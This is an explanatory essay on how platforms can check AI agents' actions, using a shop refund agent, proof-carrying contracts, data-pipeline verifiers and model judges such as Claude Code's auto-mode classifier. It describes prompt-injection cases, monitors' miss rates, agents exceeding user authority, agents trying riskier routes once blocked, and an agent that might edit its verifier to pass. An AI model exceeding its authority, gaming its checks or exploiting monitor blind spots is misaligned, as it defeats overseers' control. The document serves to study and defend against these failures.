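A platform that received more facts would not receive them all at once. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed. Software can compare the plan with the instructions before the robot moves. Learning that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building, and only the control software can check the robot's motion as it happens. They conclude that no single guardrail can certify all of this, though they accept that one component could contain the separate stages. Their argument is therefore more about when a check can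 happen than about who should build it. For a refund, a check made before `lookup_order` returns cannot take the order into account.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the same kind of argument about computer networks. Some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with knowledge available to the application at the ends of the network, so the network cannot provide them by itself. A partial version in the network may still improve performance.

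"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet, the disk may misread the file, a program may miscopy it, or either computer may crash. A careful program therefore reads the copy back from the receiving disk, computes its checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file), compares it with the original's, and tries again if they differ. With this check in place, better checks inside the network only reduce the number of retries.

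Programmers at M.I.T. used a network that checked each packet on every hop, and they assumed this made transfers reliable without a final comparison. But one gateway computer swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data between its own buffers, and no hop-by-hop check covered that copying. Parts of an operating system's source code passed through the gateway many times, and the owners had to correct files by hand from old listings. Similarly, the shop's gate checks the refund call accurately but doesn't detect the error that occurred before the call existed.

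Two of the paper's smaller examples are even closer to the shop's case. A network can discard duplicate messages that it creates itself, but if an application repeats a request, the repeat looks like a new message, and only the application can recognise it as a duplicate. The shop's likely second payment for the lamp, under a different order number, is this kind of duplicate. In the other example, a bank's routine audits will uncover a withdrawal from the wrong account, an error that the underlying data system cannot recognise.

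The lower layers are still useful, and in one respect the paper supports giving the platform more to do. Applications need their own encryption to establish who sent a message, but Saltzer and colleagues also see value in having the network encrypt all traffic, because this stops a misbehaving program from deliberately sending out information in the clear. A misbehaving program should be contained by a layer it doesn't control. The refund limits provide this containment, so they are worth having even though they can't identify the right order.

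Foster applies the argument to agents and concludes that the agent, which knows its goals, bears ultimate responsibility for achieving them correctly. But knowing its goals may not be enough for an agent to check its own work. The file-copying program could detect errors because it had the original to compare with the copy. The refund agent has only its own reading of a message, and if that reading is wrong, a refund checked against it will pass despite the error. The customer knows what she meant, so an end-to-end check has to go back to her or to something she has supplied. Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying the ends takes some care.

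### The C in ACID

Database designers divided the work in a similar way. *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) coined the acronym ACID for four properties of a transaction. A database can supply three of them to any application without information about what the data means: atomicity and isolation, both discussed earlier, and durability, which means that committed results survive later failures.

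Unlike the other ACID properties, consistency depends on the application. It means that a transaction commits only legal results, and the application determines what is legal (Helland, *ACID*, 2021). The application decides when a set of changes is complete, so it can enforce its own rules, such as an airline's special treatment of frequent flyers, before committing them. Apple's documentation for the database FoundationDB likewise places such constraints in "the application domain".

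Haerder and Reuter's standard example is a program that transfers money by subtracting an amount from one account and adding it to another. If a clerk types the wrong account number, the total still balances and the transaction commits. By their definition, the transaction is correct despite its faulty data, and the bank can only compensate for it. Gray (1981) compares this to a contract, which the parties adjust through later dealings rather than erase. The refund for order 1042 is a correct transaction in this sense.

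Databases can enforce any business rule that somebody declares in a checkable form. The examples in *consistency alphabet soup* (2013), a post on the computing blog Hacking, Distributed, include the rules that a firm can't have produced more cars than it has bought engines, and that the number of records in a personnel database must equal the number of people the chief executive has hired. For the second rule, the database can compare the number of records with the number the chief executive gives it, but if she has forgotten somebody, it will enforce the wrong number.

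So the C in ACID (consistency) supports a limited form of the argument. The platform can enforce the application's rules, but the application has to supply them, and they are only as good as the information the application has.

### A platform that does know the task

The most obvious objection to the first premise is a platform built for a single purpose, such as shop refunds. It could store every order, make customers choose the damaged item from a list, and refuse any refund that doesn't match an open complaint. The complaint would be about order 1041, so the platform would reject `refund(1042, 80)`.

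This objection shows that the first premise describes general-purpose platforms, not all platforms. A shop that can buy such a product probably should. But the product catches the error because its makers built part of the application's work into it, including asking the customer which item she means. The platform still can't distinguish a loose bulb from a broken lamp, and it will refund the customer who wanted a replacement by Saturday unless its form offers that option.

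Saltzer and colleagues considered a comparable design, in which the receiving computer takes responsibility for ensuring that an application acts on each message. They judged that this could replace a final confirmation for "some, but not all" applications. The design fails, for instance, if the application may refuse the request, or if one action should happen only when several others succeed. They also note that when a shared layer takes on a function, applications that don't need it still incur its overhead.

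*Proof-carrying contracts* are a more ambitious objection, because the platform stays general and the users supply the facts of the task. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties write their agreement in a formal language before work starts, and every tool call must come with a mathematical proof that it keeps the agreement. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy.

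In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating yet, so no valid proof exists that the booking is allowed, and the call fails. The agent then requests the rating, which comes back as 5, and a second request returns the same result. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and that call fails too. The Airlock can enforce these rules without a theory of the agent's motives. The agency receives its €300 fee only when the agent has proved that the bookings are confirmed and the visa has been granted.

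On paper, the design answers the first premise about as well as any design could, though the travel session is schematic and the theory so far covers only one agent under one contract. The remaining problem is getting the facts into the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". For questions that no formula captures, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties name an expert in advance, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and treat its answer as true. The guarantee is then only that the hotel has a recorded rating of 7, and the family may still find it unsuitable. The shop would face the same difficulty with this design as with a handle for a single order, because somebody has to establish the order number first.

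The second premise is weaker for actions that look wrong whatever the task, such as deleting a production database together with all its backups, which hardly anyone wants to do. A platform can forbid such actions without information about the task. However, actions that are always wrong are rarer than they seem. Siu and colleagues found an innocent reading even for an injected task that forwards a Facebook security code to an outsider. Forbidding that action relies on innocent uses being rare, which is probably true for security codes.

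The conclusion still holds, although a general platform can often establish that an action is wrong. It can't establish that an action is right, because passing every common rule doesn't settle the facts of the particular case.

### Whether anyone can verify intent

Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can verify a user's intent on behalf of a platform that lacks it. They point out that a system can determine afterwards whether a payment stayed under budget by looking up what it spent, but not whether the payment was what the user wanted, because the evidence would be a state of mind that no system can observe. They therefore call "verified intent" a category error. A system should report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an estimate of how well the action matches the user's intent, labelled as uncertain.

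Bhatia and Neuman's main example is Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It uses cryptography to tie an agent's purchase to a person's authorisation, including the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, with no claim that cryptography enforces them. Bhatia and Neuman do not object to the engineering, but they worry that auditors and regulators will take the name to mean more than it does.

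They also doubt that feedback can fill the gap, because it measures what people tolerate and depends heavily on how things turned out. The lamp customer, for example, got $80 and a polite email about her lamp, so she would probably have given the agent the top rating even though it refunded the wrong order.

Even so, "category error" is too strong for most of what a shop's customers want. The customer had two orders and meant one of them. The agent could have asked, "Shall I refund $80 for the lamp, order 1041?", and she could have agreed or corrected it, without the agent needing access to her mind. People routinely establish unobservable facts with enough confidence to act, though they may still be wrong. The shop, for example, has only a photo and the customer's account to verify that the lamp arrived broken.

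They are wrong often enough to make the objection serious. The Keeta customer clicked "confirm" on a card that showed the order they had just rejected. A log could prove that the click happened, but the click did not express what the customer wanted.

What a user has stated may differ from what she wants. Once she has chosen order 1041, whether the refund matches her choice is a question about rules, and it has a definite answer afterwards. The match between her choice and what she wants is an assumption about the world, like the damping in the turnstile. This assumption is very safe when she is choosing between a lamp and a kettle. It is much weaker for "find us a nice hotel", partly because the family may not yet have a view on whether they mind a noisy street. Bhatia and Neuman are right about requests like the hotel one, and their advice on labels is sound for all requests. A company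 can back up the claim that "the user approved this amount and this merchant", and it should say that instead of saying it has verified her intent.

How far an estimate of intent can be trusted when a model produces it is a separate, empirical matter.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Bhatia and Neuman report that Shi and colleagues, in a 2025 review of agent security, used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify in general whether an agent's behaviour has a given semantic property, such as correctness, across all inputs. Bhatia and Neuman rightly do not base their own case on this argument.

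Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property. "Pays the right refund on every valid claim" is such a property, if somebody has defined "right" precisely.

Suppose an algorithm *D* could decide whether any given refund program is correct. Take any program *M* and write a new refund program that first runs *M*, ignores its result, and then behaves like a refund program known to be correct. If *M* finishes, the new program pays every claim correctly. If *M* runs forever, the new program never pays anyone. We could therefore use *D*'s output for the new program to determine whether *M* finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so *D* cannot exist.

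This rules out a program that can reliably determine, from any agent's code, whether the agent will always refund correctly. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that always refuses refunds never overpays. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a single call to a language model, because the model reads and writes a limited amount of text. The number of possible inputs is then finite, but there are far too many to check, so the obstacle is practical.

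The theorem also does not explain why intent is hard to check, because it covers precisely defined properties. A request for a nice hotel is hard to check because nobody has defined "nice".

Without relying on the theorem, Foster recommends enforcing the important limits outside the agent, for instance with a reference monitor, because checking every course of action the agent might generate may be intractable. The Airlock and the shop's gate both work this way. They examine one proposed action at a time, which is far easier than checking an agent's entire behaviour. Comparing 80 with 200, or one order number with another, always finishes.

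## Correctness checks written by the application and run by the platform

The shop has information that a general-purpose platform lacks, such as what each item costs and which returns the shop accepts. Its developers can write some of this information into a verifier, a deterministic test for results. The platform runs the verifier and ensures that no result takes effect without passing it.

### Enforcement and certification

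Clark, a computer scientist at M.I.T., and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, divided the work this way in a 1987 paper on business computing. They argued that security research had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected integrity, the protection of a company's records from fraud and error. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the results of a meeting at which 38 specialists examined the proposal.

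The model distinguishes trusted data, such as the shop's refund ledger, from untrusted input, such as a customer's message. Its four enforcement rules are the same for every application. Users may change trusted data only through approved programs, they need explicit authorisation for each program, they must prove their identity, and only a security officer may change the authorisations. A system can enforce these rules without information about what the data means.

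Five certification rules depend on the application, so people have to verify that they hold. The trusted data must agree with the real world, and each approved program must turn valid data into valid data. The programs must also log every operation and reject bad input. The company must separate duties so that nobody can complete a sensitive process alone. In a purchase, for example, different people request the goods, issue the order, receive the delivery and authorise the payment.

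The shop's platform can guarantee that only the `refund` program writes to the refund ledger. If the program's author forgot to include sales tax, the platform will still run it. According to a summary in Katzke and Ruthberg, Clark and Wilson tried to keep the certification rules few because certification is generally much harder than enforcement.

In this model, the agent takes the user's place and chooses which approved program to run and with what input. Certifying the `refund` program doesn't show that the agent was right to run it on order 1042.

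### Code that arrives with a proof

Certification is slow when a person has to examine every program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a machine could do the examining for some properties. They considered an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, which has to run code from a source it can't trust:

1. The kernel publishes a safety policy.
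2. The supplier sends a program together with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the program can run without further checks.

This method, called proof-carrying code, doesn't require the kernel to trust the supplier, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who sends it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* adds that the host can check a proof without cryptography or outside help. The supplier has the harder task of producing the proof. When Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic, they found this task to be the main practical difficulty.

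The proof shows only that the code follows the published policy. A packet filter that stays within its permitted memory but selects the wrong traffic can still carry a valid proof.

### A function from a branch to true or false

Bauplan's researchers adapted this idea to agents that repair data pipelines. They took the protocol, and most of their title, from Necula and Lee (1998), in *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*, which concerned an earlier kind of software agent. In Tagliabue and Greco's version, the engineer who owns the data sets the conditions, and the agent's evidence is the set of tables it has produced. The engineer writes a verifier with the type

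*Branch* → *bool*,

a function that takes a data branch and returns true or false. The agent works on its own branch, and the platform merges the branch into production only if the verifier returns true.

Tagliabue and colleagues add two safeguards: the engineer registers the verifier in the platform, and a person still confirms the merge after the verifier passes. Registration matters because an agent that could edit the verifier might change the test instead of repairing the pipeline.

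A verifier is far easier to write than a proof about a program, because it only has to check one result, while the proof must cover every run. For example, an engineer who could not prove that a pipeline always produces sensible tables can still write a query to check tonight's tables.

For the self-repair prototype described earlier, Tagliabue and Greco recreated a real failure, in which the release of NumPy 2.0 (a Python library for numerical work) caused crashes in software that used pandas 2.0 (a library for handling tables). They gave the agent tools to read logs, query tables, create branches and start runs. In a sample run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent read the logs, inspected the data, opened debugging branches and specified changes to the software environment in code.

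Production stayed unharmed even when a model failed, but this is more evidence for the branches than for the verifier. A harder test for the verifier would be a repair that runs to the end and produces plausible but wrong tables. Tagliabue and Greco say that agents can't push silent bugs into production any more than humans can, but this depends on what the engineer thought to check.

### A price list that passes every check

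Suppose the shop keeps its price list on such a platform. Every night a pipeline builds the list from a supplier's file of 4,000 products. One night the supplier renames a column and the pipeline crashes. An agent repairs it on a branch, and the platform runs the developer's verifier, which might look like this:

```python
def verifier(branch):
    prices = branch.table("prices")
    return (
        3900 <= prices.row_count() <= 4100
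        and prices.column_type("price") == "decimal"
        and prices.missing_values("price") == 0
    )
```

The supplier's file now has two columns, `list_price` and `net_price`, that could replace the missing one. The agent picks `net_price`, which is what the shop pays the supplier. The new table has 4,000 rows, every price is a decimal number, and none is missing, so the verifier returns true. If the employee who confirms the merge looks only at that result, the lamp goes on sale for $48 instead of $80.

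The developer could add a rule that rejects the list if more than 5% of prices have moved by more than 20% since yesterday. This would catch the wrong column, because nearly every price would fall at once. But it would also reject a correct list on the first day of a sale and accept a list in which only the lamp's price is wrong. A rule against selling below cost wouldn't help, since $48 is what the lamp cost.

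Row counts and column types are popular checks because they are easy to write. Doshi and colleagues recommend using a method from safety engineering that starts from the possible losses. The developer lists the people the agent's work affects, what each of them values, and what losing it would mean. The developer then identifies which system behaviour could cause that loss and writes a requirement against it, precise enough for a program to check. For the price list, the shop values its margin, which it loses when it publishes a price nobody intended. A developer who starts from that loss will probably write a check on prices before one on row counts.

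Tests generated systematically from written rules can still miss many requirements. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generated test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare from structured descriptions of each industry's rules. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented customers, but their advantage over prompting a model for tests was not statistically reliable. The figures don't carry over directly to verifiers because these tests were meant to run before deployment, but turning written rules into checks is a similar task.

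Tuan and Sanyal also describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A verifier that received the altered names could have missed the same two people even if it compared the names with the list correctly.

### Contracts in which every call needs a proof

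Bauplan's verifier runs once, when the work is finished. An agent that pays people can't hold its payments on a branch until then, so Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock, described earlier, requires a proof that each call satisfies the contract before the call runs.

The contract contains a condition *C* on the recorded state of the system. For the shop, *C* could be that today's refunds and fees come to at most $1,000. The agent sees only part of the state, its view *v*. Each tool comes with a model *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which lists every state *s*′ that could occur while the tool runs on input *i* from state *s*, including half-finished and failed attempts. Before a call runs, the agent must prove that

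for every state *s* of the running contract with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*), at least one *s*′ satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), and every such *s*′ satisfies *C*(*s*′).

This means the call must keep the contract in every outcome that the model allows and from every starting point that the agent can't rule out. The words "at least one" are needed because, if the model listed no outcomes for a call, the statement about every outcome would be trivially true, and the agent could make that call with no guarantee about its effects.

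Suppose the payment company may charge a fee of up to $2 per refund, and today's total is $920. An $80 refund would bring the total to $1,000, but the model allows for a fee that would bring it to $1,002, so no proof exists and the call fails. If today's total were $915, the same refund would bring it to at most $997, and the proof would be simple arithmetic. If the platform hid the total from the agent, the proof would have to work for every total up to $1,000, which is impossible, so the agent could never pay a refund.

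While the agent looks for a proof, the state may change, and the Airlock runs its own control steps, which reread the state and can end the contract at its deadline. The agent's proof must therefore also cover a stated number of these steps, and it expires if the agent takes longer than that.

The people who write such a contract don't have to work out in advance which calls are safe. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where it is easy to state that the car must not crash but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. A conventional policy engine also has to decide each request itself, so it can only enforce rules it can evaluate on the spot. The Airlock only checks a proof that somebody else has found. The difference hardly matters for the shop's daily cap, which a gate can check by adding two numbers. Proofs are more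 useful for conditions that take more reasoning to check.

### From the records to the world

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that *C* holds from the moment the contract starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. But *C* is a statement about records, and a budget that holds in the records may not hold in reality if a hotel charges an unrecorded fee. Let *w* be the actual situation and let *ρ*(*w*, *s*) mean that the records *s* describe it correctly. The designer needs *ρ* to stay true while the tools run, which the paper calls fidelity. The designer also needs adequacy:

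*ρ*(*w*, *s*) and *C*(*s*) ⟹ *Safe*(*w*),

which means that whenever accurate records satisfy the contract, the world is as the parties wanted it. With the other assumptions, the full guarantee depends on seven conditions. The failures in this table are invented examples for the shop:

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
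| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything the tool can do to the recorded state | The model leaves out a fee that the payment company sometimes charges |
| Start and control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and the Airlock's own steps keep it there | The contract starts on a day when refunds already exceed $1,000 |
| Execution integrity | The host runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
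| Fidelity | The records keep describing the world correctly | The payment company pays a refund twice and reports it once |
| Adequacy | The contract's condition is enough to protect what the parties care about | The contract limits refunds but not store credit |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through checked calls | The agent finds a payment key in a file and uses it directly |

Nothing in the table requires the agent to be honest or competent. The shop could switch to another model without repeating the analysis, whereas it would have to repeat an audit of the model's behaviour. It still has to rely on the people who describe the tools, run the host and operate the outside services.

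A record's fidelity depends on what it means. "The hotel confirmed the booking at noon" stays true if the hotel cancels at three, but "we have a room" does not. Ciliberto and colleagues have the tool enter each payment instruction in a protected register before sending it, and keep it there even if the request times out, because the payment company may still act on it. The register then never understates what the agent has committed, provided the company accepts instructions only by this route and stays within the limit on each one.

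A contract can be inadequate because it omits a requirement. For example, it might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then prove every step correct and still leave the family with a useless trip. One proposal is to use another model to draft contracts, explain the clauses in ordinary language, and look for outcomes that would satisfy the contract but that the parties wouldn't want. If the model showed the family the mismatched trip before they signed, they could add the missing clause.

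The evidence so far is theoretical. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in the proof language Lean but left the evaluation of practical use to later work. They say it should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and what resources the process uses. They also want completed tasks reported alongside violations and refusals, since a system that rejects every call would never break a contract. Without such a test, nobody knows how often an agent would be unable to take a safe action because it couldn't prove the action safe.

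### Tools with fewer ways to go wrong

Commercial policy engines that check a tool's arguments, such as the AWS gate described earlier, offer a much simpler version of the same arrangement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Cedar, that gate's policy language, as a case where developers proved properties of a model of the software and tested the real software against that model. This is a good reason to expect the engine to apply a rule as written. But in Clark and Wilson's terms, the customer who writes the rule still has to certify it, and the AWS sample that refuses a refund of exactly $500 would fail certification.

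An argument rule can cap `amount` at $200, but the right limit for the lamp is $80, which doesn't appear in the call. The shop could have the platform look up the price and compare it with `amount`. Alternatively, the developers could remove the argument by replacing `refund(order, amount)` with `refund_item(order_line)`, where an order line is one item on one order. The new tool would look up what the customer paid, refund exactly that, and mark the line as refunded.

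The agent can no longer enter a wrong amount because it doesn't enter an amount at all. It also can't refund the $240 table in two halves or refund the same line twice. Clark and Wilson's approved programs work similarly. The business rule is inside the only program that can change the data, so every user follows it.

The agent can still choose the wrong order. If it passes the kettle's line to the new tool, the customer receives $95 instead of $80. The mistake now costs the shop $15 more, but the customer is more likely to notice it.

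The narrower tool also prevents some correct refunds. The customer with the scratched kettle agreed to keep it for an $80 refund, but `refund_item` can only refund the full $95. The shop has to build another tool for partial refunds or send such cases to an employee.

The developers could go further and make the tool accept only a complaint number. The customer would file the complaint by clicking on the damaged item, so the agent wouldn't choose the item. In the travel contract, the `sendPassport` tool similarly takes only a recipient. The Airlock holds the passport and never shows the agent its contents, so the agent can't paste them into an email.

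Doshi and colleagues prefer agents built for one task for much the same reason, since it is hard to state precise requirements for a general-purpose assistant. A refund agent with three tools can have three narrow requirements, but requirements for a coding agent are harder to state because it needs a command line, which can do almost anything.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

One objection is that a complete verifier would be as hard to write as the task itself. To catch every bad refund, it would have to determine which item the customer means and whether that item is broken, and a developer who could program that wouldn't need an agent. For the price list, a complete verifier would be a second pipeline that recalculates all 4,000 prices. If the same developer wrote both pipelines and misread the supplier's file, both would probably contain the same error.

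This is right about some tasks, but many others are much easier to check than to do. Ciliberto and colleagues compare checking a proof to checking a solved puzzle. Finding an hour when eight people are free means searching eight calendars, but checking a proposed hour takes only eight lookups. An engineer may spend an afternoon working out why a pipeline crashes, but checking whether the repaired pipeline still crashes takes only one run. In these cases, the developer can say exactly what counts as success without saying how to achieve it.

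Checking is also quick when the application has an independent record to compare with. The shop can match its refund ledger against the payment company's statement in seconds, however long it took to decide the refunds. This reveals missing and duplicate payments, but not refunds on the wrong order, because both records show the same wrong order number.

Checking saves little work when the task is itself a judgement. To verify that a photo shows a broken lamp, someone or something has to look at the photo and answer the same question again. A summary of a long contract is only partly easy to check. A program can confirm that every figure in the summary appears in the contract, but finding out whether it omits an important clause requires reading the contract.

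A verifier can also be useful without being complete. The shop writes it once and runs it on every refund, so a week of work may be worthwhile if it covers ten thousand refunds. The verifier only has to catch enough costly mistakes to justify the work of writing it and the false alarms.

Even a crude check could have caught the mistake in the lamp refund. The agent refunded order 1042, which contained a kettle, and then emailed the customer about her lamp. If the platform had held back both actions until the end of the task, as Atomix does with irreversible effects, it could have run a verifier that looks for the refunded item's name in the email. The verifier would have found no mention of a kettle and stopped both actions. That mismatch is enough to show that something is wrong, so the verifier doesn't have to work out which item the customer meant. It would raise a false alarm on a correct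 refund if the email said "lamp" and the catalogue said "table light", and it would miss the error if the agent had also written "kettle" in the email.

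## Model judges and human approval

Searching an email for the word "kettle" is a crude substitute for reading it. A model or an employee could read the email together with the customer's complaint and the order, and estimate whether the refund is for the item she complained about. No exact rule covers that question, so the platform would rely on the model or employee as a judge, and every judge is sometimes wrong. The platform can guarantee that each refund goes to the judge and that a refusal blocks the payment, but not that the judge decides correctly.

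### Misses and false blocks

A judge's miss rate is the share of bad actions that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of good actions that it blocks. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, of which 20 are wrong, and the judge has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%. It blocks 18 of the 20 wrong refunds and 49 of the 980 correct ones. The judge makes the right decision on 95% of the refunds, yet nearly three quarters of those it blocks are correct, and an employee who handles them will soon learn that most are.

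Most judges produce a score, and the platform blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad actions but also blocks more good ones. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of bad actions caught against the share of good actions blocked at every threshold, from allowing everything to blocking everything.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks when in doubt, and a slower second stage rechecks the actions that the first stage flagged. Adding the second stage lowers the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of missed actions in a set of dangerous ones from 6.6% to 17%.

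### Why better information matters more than extra judges

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that there is a best possible curve for any given information. The best rule computes how much more likely the evidence would be if the action were bad than if it were good, and blocks the action when that ratio is high enough. Let roc(*β*) be the false-block rate of this rule when it misses a share *β* of violations. No other rule with the same information and a miss rate of at most *β*, including a vote among several judges, can block fewer good actions. Real judges may fall well short of their best curve, so a stronger model can still help, but only up to that limit.

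A judge that sees only `refund(1042, 80)` has very little ability to tell whether the refund is right, because the same call would be correct for a customer with a scratched kettle lid.

Ray tested this with 123 pairs of actions. The two actions in each pair were identical, as were the instructions behind them, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the action can only guess which is unauthorised. A judge that also sees where the instruction came from must still be capable enough to use that information. Given the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised action the higher score in 96.7% of pairs (counting ties as half). A judge with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than guessing.

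Adding a second judge often just moves the system along the curve. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, 1,215 access requests from public examples for policy engines. It wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. The researchers then required approval from a second model as well. This removed the one wrong approval, but the second model vetoed 171 lawful requests. (The engines compute the exact answer to all of these requests, so nobody should use a judge for them in service, but that also makes them a clean test.)

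More information can also make a model judge worse. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Including both made the classifier perform worse in Anthropic's tests. A language model can't be relied on to ignore a persuasive argument, whereas an ideal judge would ignore anything misleading, so extra information couldn't make it worse.

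This design would have trouble with the lamp refund because the classifier would receive the complaint about a lamp and the call `refund(1042, 80)`, but not the lookup result that lists order 1042 as a kettle. Anthropic accepts that the classifier similarly can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented a job number the user never mentioned. The shop could avoid the problem by having its platform fetch the order record and give it to the judge directly.

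### From one decision to a whole run

Small error rates add up over a run. Suppose 2% of an agent's steps are violations, the judge misses 10% of them, and the steps are independent. Each step then has a 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 chance of being a missed violation, and the chance of at least one in a 50-step run is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Getting this down to 1% would require a judge that misses only about 1% of violations. The errors may share a cause, such as an ambiguous product name that misleads both the agent and the judge. The misses then cluster in fewer runs, but the average is still one missed violation per ten runs.

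A company can turn a judge's scores into a formal guarantee by calibrating the threshold on examples whose right answers are known. Ray uses a method called conformal calibration, in which the company collects known violations and chooses a threshold that lets very few of them through. If the company keeps the miss rate per step at or below *δ*/*H*, the probability that a run of *H* steps contains a missed violation is at most *δ*.

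This guarantee is statistical even when the platform runs the judge. It holds on average over many runs and possible sets of examples, not for any particular refund. It also assumes that future violations resemble the collected ones, so error rates measured on ordinary text do not apply to text written to deceive the judge.

The method also needs many examples. For 50 steps and a 5% limit, the miss rate per step must be at most 0.1%. By the standard formula, the shop would need about a thousand known wrong refunds before the method could allow any refund. Calibrating on whole recorded runs instead of single steps avoids dividing the limit by 50 and can require far fewer examples.

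### A judge that blocks most calls

Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 of them attackers' goals. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen attacker's goal higher than a randomly chosen user task. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of violations, every threshold blocked everything, because the sample was too small for any other result. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, and the formula adds one imaginary miss as a safety margin. One miss in 18 or 19 is already more than 5%, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything. At the more informative 10% target, a judge running on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.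 The judges also saw the instructions without any context, and Siu and colleagues argue that an instruction alone often can't show whether a request is legitimate.

Ray then put judges in front of a working agent and ran 949 attack episodes under each condition:

| Gate | Successful attacks (of 949) | Share of calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| 3B judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
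| 7B judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The improvement with the 7B judge could be due to chance. The 3B judge clearly reduced attacks, but a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also stop most attacks, so the result is weak evidence of good judgement. The agent and both judges were small models, much weaker than the ones companies now deploy, and the agent failed most of its tasks even without a gate.

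When a judge blocks an agent, the agent tries something else, and the next attempt may be worse. This probably matters for larger models too. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, the 3B judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without a gate, but five attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. The 7B judge prevented 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only with the gate. Ray proves that tests without a gate can't predict how an agent will respond to being blocked, since two agents can behave identically until the first refusal and then differ. A company therefore has to test the agent and the judge together.

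### Judges in commercial coding agents

Tests with stronger models show much better results, but the figures vary widely between tests. Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, so the true rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

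An independent study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses on harder cases. The researchers wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but which left open how much the agent might change. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason is that auto mode allows file edits inside the project without asking the classifier, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the difference in workload and do not claim that Anthropic's figures are wrong. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test, which was run in April 2026.

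OpenAI uses a similar judge for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and the judge reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The 99% approval rate shows that the judge rarely blocks the agent, but it doesn't measure how many approvals were correct. On invented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the judge missed 9.7%.

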